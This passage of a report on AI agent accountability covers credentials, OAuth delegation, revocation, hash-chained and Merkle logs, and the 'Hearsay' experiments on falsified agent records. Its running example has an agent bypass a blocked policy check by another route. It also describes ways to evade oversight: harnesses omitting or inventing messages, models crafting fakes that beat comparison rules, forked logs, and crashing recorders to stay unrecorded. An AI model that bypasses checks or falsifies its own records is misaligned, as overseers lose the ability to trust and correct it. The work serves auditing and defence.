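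Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth (a protocol for granting access) together in production. But these systems work best within a single company. The adjuster's firm has no reason to let its software accept a certificate from the insurer's internal systems unless the two firms have already agreed to it.

### Credentials for outsiders

W3C's verifiable credentials can carry a statement from one organisation to another. Here the insurer is the issuer, the email agent is the holder and the adjuster is the verifier. The credential contains the agent's public key and its permission to email adjusters.

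When the agent contacts the adjuster, the adjuster's software replies with a fresh random number. The harness signs this number with the agent's private key and returns it with the credential. The adjuster's software checks the insurer's signature on the credential, then uses the public key inside the credential to check the signature on the number. This second signature shows that the sender holds the agent's key and has not just copied the credential from an earlier exchange. The adjuster doesn't have to contact the insurer.

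One agent can hold credentials from several issuers. The company that trained the model could sign a statement about the model, an auditor could sign the results of a test, and the insurer could sign the permission to send email. The adjuster would have little reason to accept the auditor's word about the permission, or the insurer's about how the model was trained, because neither would know these things at first hand.

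Otsuka and colleagues describe zero-knowledge methods that let a holder prove one fact from a credential without disclosing the rest. For instance, the agent could prove that the insurer authorised it to discuss this claim while keeping its other permissions private. They also name Indicio as a company that already issues verifiable credentials to agents.

None of this helps if the adjuster doesn't know the issuer, since a fraudster can invent an official-sounding organisation and sign valid credentials for any agent. The adjuster needs another reason to trust the issuer, such as a contract or a regulator's list of licensed insurers, which somebody has to maintain. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even identity systems whose makers call them decentralised depend on central registries and shared rules. A small firm that cannot take part in these may have its agent refused even if the agent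 is harmless.

Cards that agents publish about themselves are weaker still, because the operator is both the issuer and the subject. A signature on such a card shows who published the claims, but adds no independent support for them.

### Delegation

The insurer's credential gives the agent general permission. A relying party may also need to know who asked for a particular action and what that person allowed. For this, companies can use OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind web pages that ask people whether an app may read their calendar.

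The AIMS draft (IETF, 2026) explains how an agent would get permission to act for a user. Suppose an employee wants the email agent to look up an insurance claim. The agent sends her browser to the insurer's authorisation server, a program that issues permissions. She logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its identity with its workload credential. The token names the employee, the agent, the system that should accept it and the actions it permits.

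The agent never receives the employee's password, and the database can record both her name and the agent's. Under the draft, she has to approve the access at the authorisation server, because a click in the agent's window does not count as authorisation.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) argues for extending OAuth so that websites can tell whom an agent acts for and within what limits, as well as which agent it is. One token would describe the agent, and another would record the delegation, linking the agent to the user and stating the limits of the grant. Because people tend to give agents instructions in ordinary language, the paper also proposes translating those instructions into access rules that servers can enforce and people can inspect.

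How much a grant prevents depends on its wording. If the employee's token permits the agent to "read claims", the database will return all forty records, and every signature will be valid. If the token permits the agent to read only one claim, identified by number, the database can refuse the others. The mail server could not easily enforce the same limit, because it would have to open the attachment and work out which customer each record belongs to. A precise limit is useful only if the system enforcing it can check whether the agent is keeping to it.

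The AIMS draft recommends transaction tokens for work inside a service. Each token is valid for one transaction with particular details. An attacker who finds an ordinary access token in a log file may be able to use it to start a new payment or increase the amount of an existing one. A transaction token for a $200 payment would not work for a payment of $2,000.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. If the buyer is present, she signs a "mandate" for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later without her, she signs the conditions, such as the type of goods and a maximum price. In a dispute, the merchant can show what she approved. But if she signed only a price limit and a vague description, the agent could buy something she didn't want without breaking the mandate.

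### Chains of agents

Suppose the email agent now hands the database search to a sub-agent. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions the employee is allowed to take, *A*₁ the set she grants to the email agent and *A*₂ the set that the email agent grants to the sub-agent. Each hand-over may only narrow the authority:

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀,

where ⊆ means that every action in the set on its left also belongs to the set on its right. The employee might be allowed to read all open claims and write to anyone. She permits the email agent to read one claim and write to one adjuster, and the email agent permits the sub-agent only to read that claim. If the sub-agent tries to send an email, or to read a different claim, the request falls outside *A*₂ and the receiving system should refuse it. The same rule applies to time, so the sub-agent's permission should end no later than the email agent's.

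To enforce this rule, the database would need signed evidence of every hand-over from the employee to the sub-agent, which no deployed protocol yet provides for longer chains. Otsuka and colleagues point out that systems also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If the email agent's token grants "read claims" and the sub-agent's grants "access customer files, northern region", a person might be able to work out whether the second permission is narrower, but a program cannot unless someone has defined how the terms relate. One company can define them for its own systems, but when the sub-agent belongs to a different company, both have to agree on the definitions.

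OAuth can work across company boundaries. Under the AIMS draft, the agent exchanges its token for a grant addressed to the other company's authorisation server, then uses the grant to obtain a new token there. The other company's server must trust the insurer's server to have identified the employee correctly. Each further boundary adds another server that must trust the one before it.

Signatures from every agent in the chain are not enough to prove delegation. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that visits a website through a remote browser running on another company's machine. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

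Even when an agent's grant is limited, those limits can go unenforced when it calls a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software and data. Otsuka and colleagues report that an agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool the server offers, without a separate check for each. The tool call also carries no verifiable link to the permission behind it. If the insurer put its search and payment tools on one such server, the sub-agent that is only allowed to read a claim could also use the payment tool.

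The narrowing rule also cannot prevent an agent from misusing authority it properly holds. An attacker's text might lead the email agent to write something false to the right adjuster about the right claim, and this action would be within *A*₁.

### Withdrawing a credential

An issuer may need to withdraw a credential before it expires because someone has stolen the key, the agent has misbehaved or the employee has left the firm. How quickly the withdrawal takes effect depends on how the relying party checks the credential.

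Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. A company whose key has been stolen can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites to download the new version. Meunier and Major's example directory allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours. If the company removes the key at noon, a site that downloaded the directory one minute earlier may accept the thief's signatures until almost noon the next day. Taking the whole directory offline would not help, since sites must keep their stored keys when a download fails so that an ordinary outage doesn't cut off the company's agents everywhere.

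Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a copied signature, but someone who steals the private key can sign new requests for as long as sites accept the key.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials that are renewed automatically. If an agent's certificate lasts an hour, a thief who steals it and its key at a random moment can use them for half an hour on average and an hour at most. The company can end an agent's access by not renewing its certificate. A thief who controls the machine could still obtain new certificates, because he could make his program pass SPIRE's checks. The issuing service must also be available at all times, because agents stop working when they cannot renew their certificates.

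For longer-lived credentials, the issuer can publish a status list for relying parties to check, or notify them. The AIMS draft recommends a notification system that warns only subscribers, for example when a user's session has ended or someone may be reusing a token. Recipients must then stop accepting the token, even if it has not expired.

A company can only withdraw credentials it knows about. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from the impression that companies have lost track of their agents.

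Revocation can also make an investigation harder. Once the hosting company has removed an old key from its directory, nobody can download the key to check a signature from the previous month. A website that wants to use signed requests as evidence should therefore also store the key and the time it was downloaded. Meunier and Major recommend that companies sign the directory itself, with a date. A website that keeps the signed copy can later show others that the company published the key.

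### Stolen keys, shared keys and misbehaving agents

A signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a legitimate one, and many systems make theft easier by using bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Akeyless (2026), which sells software for protecting such secrets, describes a breach at the software company Vercel. An employee had given an outside AI tool broad access through OAuth. Attackers compromised the tool's vendor and used the token to get into Vercel's internal systems and its customers' environments. Because the token was genuine, checking its signature would not have exposed them.

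Otsuka and colleagues describe a remedy called DPoP, in which the authorisation server ties each token to a key pair. The client has to sign every request with the private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. DPoP would not stop an attacker who stole both the token and the key, or who controlled the vendor's software and could make it sign requests. A company can make the key harder to copy by keeping it in protected hardware.

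When agents share a key, the log cannot show which one acted, even if nobody has stolen the key. Suppose the insurer's fifty agents all use one API key, a secret string that a program includes in its requests. The database records the same key for all of them, so an investigator cannot tell which agent read the forty records. The insurer also cannot cut off one agent without cutting off the other forty-nine. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys as agent identities because the keys work like bearer tokens, usually last a long time and don't identify the agent.

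Surveys suggest that shared keys are nevertheless common, though vendors paid for much of the research. The 45.6% figure given earlier comes from a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. A more recent summary, *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026), also reports that only 32% of enterprises give each agent its own limited identity. According to AInauten's *The agent security gap*, these figures come from 107 enterprises in a survey reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. Even with a random sample of that size, the 69% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

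Both surveys show that a large part of the industry lacks the basic separation between agents that an investigation would need. The two shares do not show that credential sharing has grown, because the survey questions may have differed and a company may let some agents share credentials while giving others their own. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

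One reason for sharing keys may be the number of credentials involved. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Issuing and renewing that many credentials by hand is impractical, and sharing a key is quicker.

An agent with its own well-protected key can still do harm. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's real infrastructure for an SQL injection attack, an attempt to slip commands into a website's database. If OpenAI's systems had signed those requests, the signatures would have been valid and correctly identified the service that sent them.

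The signature would still be useful after such an attack. The website could show OpenAI the signed requests, and OpenAI could look for the account that caused them. The website could also block the service, but if all of a provider's agents share one identity, the block affects every customer. Meunier and Major advise providers to use separate keys and directories for agents that they want websites to tell apart. A website could then block one agent and continue to serve the rest.

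### The state of the standards in October 2026

By early October 2026, neither Web Bot Auth nor AIMS was a finished standard. Meunier and Major's Web Bot Auth text became a working-group draft on 1 September, and the group intends it to become an internet standard. The WIMSE group adopted the AIMS proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and, in September, replaced it with a draft of its own. Otsuka and colleagues had criticised the first version of the proposal because its security section contained only a placeholder. By July, Kasselman and colleagues had replaced this with a short text that mostly refers to the security advice in the standards AIMS builds on.

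Some governments have begun to give advice, including Singapore, whose Cyber Security Agency published guidance in October 2025. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the guidance tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to authenticate them with verifiable credentials and short-lived tokens. It also forbids agents to pass privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

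In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It covers authentication, authorisation, protection against prompt injection, governance and non-repudiation (preventing a party from later denying what it did). The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' agents work together. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the concept paper in April and found no instructions for implementing its ideas.

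## Action logs: unaltered is not the same as complete

A credential can show that the insurer allowed its email agent to read claims and write to adjusters. An investigator needs a log to learn what the agent did on the day it sent forty records. Zhao notes that companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs reveal later changes to their entries, but an unaltered log can still lack an entry the investigator needs.

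### What an entry has to contain

An investigator should be able to reconstruct an action from its log entry. For the email, that takes six kinds of information.

| Field | Entry for the email | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The running instance, the agent's version and the employee it acted for | Which of fifty identical agents sent the email |
| Action | "Send email" | What kind of event this was |
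| Arguments | The recipient's address and a hash of the attachment | Who received which file |
| Authority | The number of the grant and the server that issued it | Whether the insurer had permitted this email |
| Result | The mail server's reply | Whether the email went out |
| Time | The time and the entry's place in the sequence | Whether the approval came before the sending |

Zhao's model entries also carry an identifier that all records of one transaction share, so an investigator can match the agent's entry with the mail gateway's. Current guidance requires less. The AIMS draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not its arguments. A log could therefore satisfy the draft by recording that the agent sent an email but not the recipient's address.

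Nian and colleagues measure such gaps with two numbers. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that are present for each recorded action. If a log has an entry for all twenty of an agent's actions, but each entry has only three of the six required fields, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that every relevant entry lacks, no one can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains.

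*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a more detailed format. The format records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since the harness may have changed the request in between. It also records the policy checks and their verdicts, any human approval, the effects, the documents the agent had read, the software versions and the chain of delegation. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between providers and may be private, and which some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log.

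Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the check that had evaluated the harmful command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the test shows that separate fields help but not how much they would help in a real investigation.

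### A chain of four entries

Suppose the agent's log for that run has four entries:

- *e*₁: the employee asks for the details of one claim to go to the adjuster
- *e*₂: the agent searches the database and receives forty records
- *e*₃: a policy check blocks the agent's first attempt to send the email
- *e*₄: the agent sends the email by another route

The third entry embarrasses the insurer, because it shows that the agent got around a check. A hash chain makes the entry harder to remove. For each entry, the harness computes

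*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Written out, the chain is

*h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)
*h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *e*₄).

Each hash depends on the one before it, so *h*₄ depends on all four entries.

If someone at the insurer deletes *e*₃ but leaves the stored hashes unchanged, anyone who recomputes the chain will notice, because *e*₄ now follows *h*₂ and H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₄) does not equal the stored *h*₄.

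But whoever controls the log can also replace the hashes. The insurer computes a new value, *h*₃′ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₄), and stores it as the last hash. The log now has three entries, and every hash matches. An auditor who receives only this log can't detect the deletion. Signing the hashes doesn't help if the insurer holds the signing key, because it can sign the new chain too.

If an outsider received *h*₄ on the evening of the run, the deletion can be detected, because the altered log ends in *h*₃′ instead. To hide it, the insurer would have to find other entries that lead to *h*₄, which is computationally infeasible. The outsider does not need to see the entries until there is a dispute, and a typical hash is only 32 bytes.

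The outsider's copy protects only the entries that came before it. If the auditor had received *h*₂ and nothing later, the insurer could still rewrite the rest of the run. Similarly, an intruder who takes over the machine can't secretly change entries that an outside copy already covers, but he can write whatever he likes from then on.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed the change to the final event, because no later hash depended on it. Their full system groups events into batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch and one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes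 for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Parties that can agree in advance on a timestamping service, or on someone else to keep the hashes, don't need a blockchain.

### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, a checker has to recompute every link after that entry. This is slow in a log of a million entries, and the checker needs to receive all the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

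For the same four entries, let *L*₁ to *L*₄ be the hashes of the individual entries. The log computes

*A* = H(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), *B* = H(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄) and *R* = H(*A* ‖ *B*).

The final hash *R*, called the root, depends on every entry. Suppose an auditor already holds *R* and wants to know whether *e*₃ is in the log. The log's operator sends *e*₃ with two hashes, *L*₄ and *A*. The auditor hashes *e*₃ to get *L*₃, combines it with *L*₄ to get *B*, and combines *A* with *B*. If the result equals *R*, the log contains *e*₃. Together, *L*₄ and *A* are called an inclusion proof, and they let the auditor check *e*₃ without reading any other entry.

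Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give about a million entries (1,048,576), so a proof for a log of that size needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 agent actions.

An outsider may also want to know whether the operator has rewritten old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The operator sends the new root *R*′ and a hash *C* that covers the four new entries. The outsider, who kept the old root, checks that

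*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *C*).

This is a consistency proof, and it shows that the old log is still the beginning of the new one. If the operator had removed *e*₃, the hash of the first half would no longer equal *R*, and the check would fail. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the proof still grows only with the number of times the log doubles in length.

The main precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certification authority that issues a false certificate can deceive a site's visitors without the site's owner knowing. Because the logs are public, the owner can check them for certificates issued in the site's name. The logs now cover billions of certificates.

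Neither kind of proof prevents an operator from keeping two versions of a log. The insurer could give the auditor the root of a log that contains *e*₃ and the adjuster the root of a log that does not. Each version would pass every check, and the deception would be discovered only if the auditor and the adjuster compared roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions. Hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of them, but comparison with the published roots detected all ten. Zhang's system, PunkGo, can export its roots for such a comparison but does not yet make the comparison itself.

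PunkGo runs on a person's own computer and records what agents do there. A trusted program writes the log so that agents can't alter it, but anyone with full control of the machine, including its owner, can stop the program and build a new tree. The log may therefore give the owner good evidence about the agent, but it is much weaker evidence for somebody in a dispute with the owner.

Certificate Transparency has another advantage that agent logs usually lack. Major browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a fraudster. But an agent's email reaches the adjuster whether or not the harness logs it. The insurer could copy the browsers' rule by making its mail gateway refuse any message that lacks a receipt from the log.

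### What a valid chain leaves out

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if the harness recorded every relevant action. Auditors of company accounts also check whether the recorded events really happened, which they call occurrence.

A hash chain with an outside checkpoint protects only integrity. If the harness never writes *e*₃, the original chain covers only the other three entries, and the outsider's copy of the last hash will match it. If the harness writes that a manager approved the email when no manager did, the chain preserves the false entry. Zhao proves that signatures and hash chains over an organisation's own records can't rule out that a violation is missing from those records.

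Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not try to ensure that the log is complete. It can reveal the loss of a whole batch of events but not an event missing from within a batch. They suggest, but have not built, a version in which the program that passes on tool calls runs on attested hardware, so that an outsider could check whether an operator had modified the program to let actions through unrecorded.

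Numbering the entries can help reveal missing ones, but a harness that numbers its own entries can skip an action and give the next number to the next action, leaving no gap. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate programs do the recording. They sit where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates work, and each program numbers everything that passes. If someone later removes an entry, the numbers have a gap. An action that takes a route with no recorder is still not recorded.

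### The Hearsay experiments

Dai and colleagues tested how far someone who was not present can rely on an agent's record. Their study, first posted in September 2026 and later extended, ran coding agents in five harnesses. Aider, cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

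These five are among the sixteen frameworks in which the researchers found no record that an outsider could check. Three of the sixteen keep an append-only log, in which new entries don't change old ones, but the framework writes the log itself. One of these logs has a checksum, which the framework also computes. The other thirteen frameworks have no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that fully met the standard. People checked some of the study's other judgements but not these.

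To test what a hash chain adds, Dai and colleagues added one to aider's own record and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, saying that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected mathematically, because aider hashed the false record as it wrote it.

Perhaps a careful reader could spot falsification that the chain can't reveal. The researchers took 115 records from the first set of runs and, in a copy of each, removed, rewrote or invented one message. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so the test concerns careful falsification. Three models and a panel of people then judged the records one at a time.

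| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged so many unaltered records that its results would be hard to use. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of the records Gemini flagged would be altered ones. About half of the records Claude flagged would be, but Claude would miss half of the alterations.

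Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful accounts, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did the same for 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged the invented statement in all 14 cases when the researchers asked directly about faithfulness, but when they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time.

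With the record, the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the first set of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they claimed corroboration for 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations than the researchers' rule supported. That rule counted a citation as corroborated if it rested on anything other than the agent's own words, including material supplied by the harness. A convincing explanation of what went wrong therefore doesn't show that the model has checked the record behind it.

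### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have two programs outside the harness keep a separate record of the same run. One sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other runs on the machine where the agent works and records every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't avoid either program or alter the ledger they write to, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest hash.

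A simple program then compares the two accounts. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out of its record. If a message appears only in the harness's record, the harness invented or rewrote it. The comparison requires no judgement about what looks suspicious, which helps because the models were no better at naming the fault when given the ledger.

The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. When the researchers tested it on altered records from the DeepSeek runs, one at a time, it detected 109 of 115 alterations. The number of false alarms is less certain because it depends on the program's list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without passing it through the model. The program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 accurate records with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, but only one after they read the records and added more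 exceptions.

The GPT-5.5 runs provided a cleaner test because the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented or rewritten messages in the 84 unaltered records. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The program flagged every record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task, so the absence of false alarms was not simply because the rules were too lenient.

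The program reported missing messages in 15 of those 84 unaltered records, and SWE-agent, which the researchers had not modified, had in fact left messages out. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, or used an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made through SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. Some gaps were too small to meet the program's normal thresholds.

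A refused call does not run, so these gaps mostly hide attempts rather than effects. Attempts can matter too, as the blocked email in the insurer's log shows. The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the three sets would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in those 33 showed that anything was missing.

### When the second writer colludes, fails or sees too little

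These results assume that the operator, who controls the ledger in this design, is honest. A dishonest operator could change the ledger to match the harness's record. The model provider keeps its own copy of each call, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs and found them identical to the ledger. When they later added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode.

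A firm that runs an open model on its own machines has no such outside copy. A developer that investigates its own agent running on its own model would itself hold the provider's copy. In both cases, comparing the records can still reveal a faulty harness, but it can't show whether the organisation is telling the truth.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a proposal to the IETF, Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT divide the record among several parties. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A shared identifier links these records. Changes to the agent's permissions are recorded separately, so an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

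In the forty-record case, the insurer would then have to make its account agree with records from the adjuster's mail server and from any outside service the agent used. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also address collusion between an agent and its recorder, a particular risk when both run on the same machine. They recommend an independent recorder or prompt registration of each record in a transparency log. Registration prevents the insurer from changing its account later, but the insurer could still register a false account.

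The proposal is an early draft that expires on 19 November 2026 unless renewed. Another IETF draft, which Bindschaedler and colleagues review, defines a format for hash-chained agent logs with optional signatures but includes no evaluation.

A second writer can also fail. In one of the DeepSeek runs, a record containing 4.5 million unusual characters crashed both programs that wrote the ledger, and the researchers had to rebuild that run's chain from files on disk. In a business, the operator has to decide whether the agent should stop or continue during such a failure. Stopping the agent means a recorder fault interrupts the firm's work, but letting it continue means an attacker can avoid being recorded by crashing the recorder first.

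A recorder may work perfectly and still capture only part of what happened. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The recorder on the machine had logged that the test program ended with an error, which exposed all 11 cases in which the harness falsified the result. But that recorder logs only whether a program succeeded, not the text it produced. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed "failed" to "passed" in a run's final output, which the harness never sent back to the model.

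The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to invent messages that would escape them. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine message succeeded because the program checked only whether the message appeared somewhere in the ledger. A small repair caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from cline.

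Complete coverage was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in a business, because during the GPT-5.5 runs the harness could reach the network only through the recorder. An insurer's agent might send email through the firm's gateway, fill in a form on the adjuster's website or pass the file to a colleague's agent. The gateway would log an email containing the forty records, but it would not log the same file sent through the web form, or an attempt that a policy check blocked before it reached the gateway.

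### The cost of keeping a record

Recording takes little time compared with the seconds a language model often needs to respond. Nian and colleagues' system checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record of it, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or about eight seconds over a thousand actions. PunkGo takes less than 1.3 milliseconds per action and can handle about 400 actions a second. The Flight Recorder, which does not check permissions, adds about 48 microseconds. Dai and colleagues' recorder delays each model call by about 1.2 milliseconds. The systems do different amounts of work, so these figures don't show which is most efficient.

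The storage needed is also manageable. The Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for ordinary logging. Dai and colleagues' ledger needs at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checks. Their version used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite the whole record at every step and the ledger kept the rewrites.

The privacy risk is a bigger drawback. A full log of the email agent's run would contain a second copy of the forty customers' records, and a second writer that copies the model's traffic would hold a third. Each copy is another place the records could leak from. Zhao therefore recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to check the policy, with limits on access and retention.

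Storing a hash instead of the attachment reduces the risk but limits what an investigator can learn. If every copy of the file is gone, the investigator can't tell from the hash whose records the file contained. Hashes also protect short pieces of information poorly, because anyone can hash every possible date of birth and see which one matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the contents but encrypt each event with its own key. The tamper-evident part of the log holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. The auditor can decrypt those events and check them against the log but can't read the rest.

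The scheme makes deletion awkward because the system derives the event keys from a key shared by each batch. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. To erase one customer's data, an operator has to either destroy the batch key, which also removes access to the other events, or re-encrypt the remaining keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would satisfy the EU's data protection law. A court that obtained the batch key could also read everything in the batch.

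### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

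Many agents will fall outside these rules. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but an agent that only sends claims correspondence would probably not count as high-risk. Even with a high-risk agent, the insurer might have lawfully deleted the log by the time a customer learned of a disclosure seven months later.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. A log that the harness writes about itself could therefore meet the basic duty without solving the problems in the Hearsay experiments.

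Technical standards may supply some of the detail. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. The European standards bodies listed their own logging standard, prEN 18229-1, as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao proposes guidance that every organisation should name a second writer for each kind of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's.

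## Published documentation: what a description can establish

The insurer keeps its agent's log, and neither the adjuster nor the forty customers will normally see it. They can read only what companies have published about the agent. Before the insurer bought the product, it also had to rely on descriptions, because it had no runs of its own to examine.

### Who writes what, and for whom

| Document | Author | Main readers | Typical contents |
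|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The company that trained the model | Firms that want to build on the model | Intended uses, training, test results and known limits of the model |
| System card | The developer of a model or product, usually at its release | Researchers, policymakers and large customers | Tests for misuse and dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards in place |
| Machine-readable agent card | The vendor or operator of an agent | Other software | The agent's name, address, skills and accepted login methods |
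| Index entry | Outside researchers | Policymakers, researchers and buyers | The same list of facts for many agents, taken mostly from public sources |

A system card can cover an agent as well as a model. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent reports tests of whether the agent follows usage policies, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, makes things up or could help with cyberattacks. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies work together, uses a different, machine-readable kind of card. This card lists what an agent offers and how to connect to it, but normally contains no safety results. Another agent's software can fetch the card and use it without a person reading it.

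All these documents describe a type of agent rather than a particular run, and their authors usually write them before the run being investigated. Suppose the vendor of the email agent states that the product can search databases, that it asks for approval before sending attachments outside the firm, and that it attached the wrong file to one in a thousand test emails. The insurer then knows what the product can do and roughly how often to expect a mistake.

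The description also gives an investigator something to compare with the log. If the vendor promised an approval step and the log shows that the email went out without one, either the product is faulty or the insurer changed a setting. Without the vendor's statement, the investigator could not tell from the log whether the missing approval was normal behaviour.

### How researchers compiled the 2025 AI Agent Index

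*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of what developers publish. It appeared in February 2026 and describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

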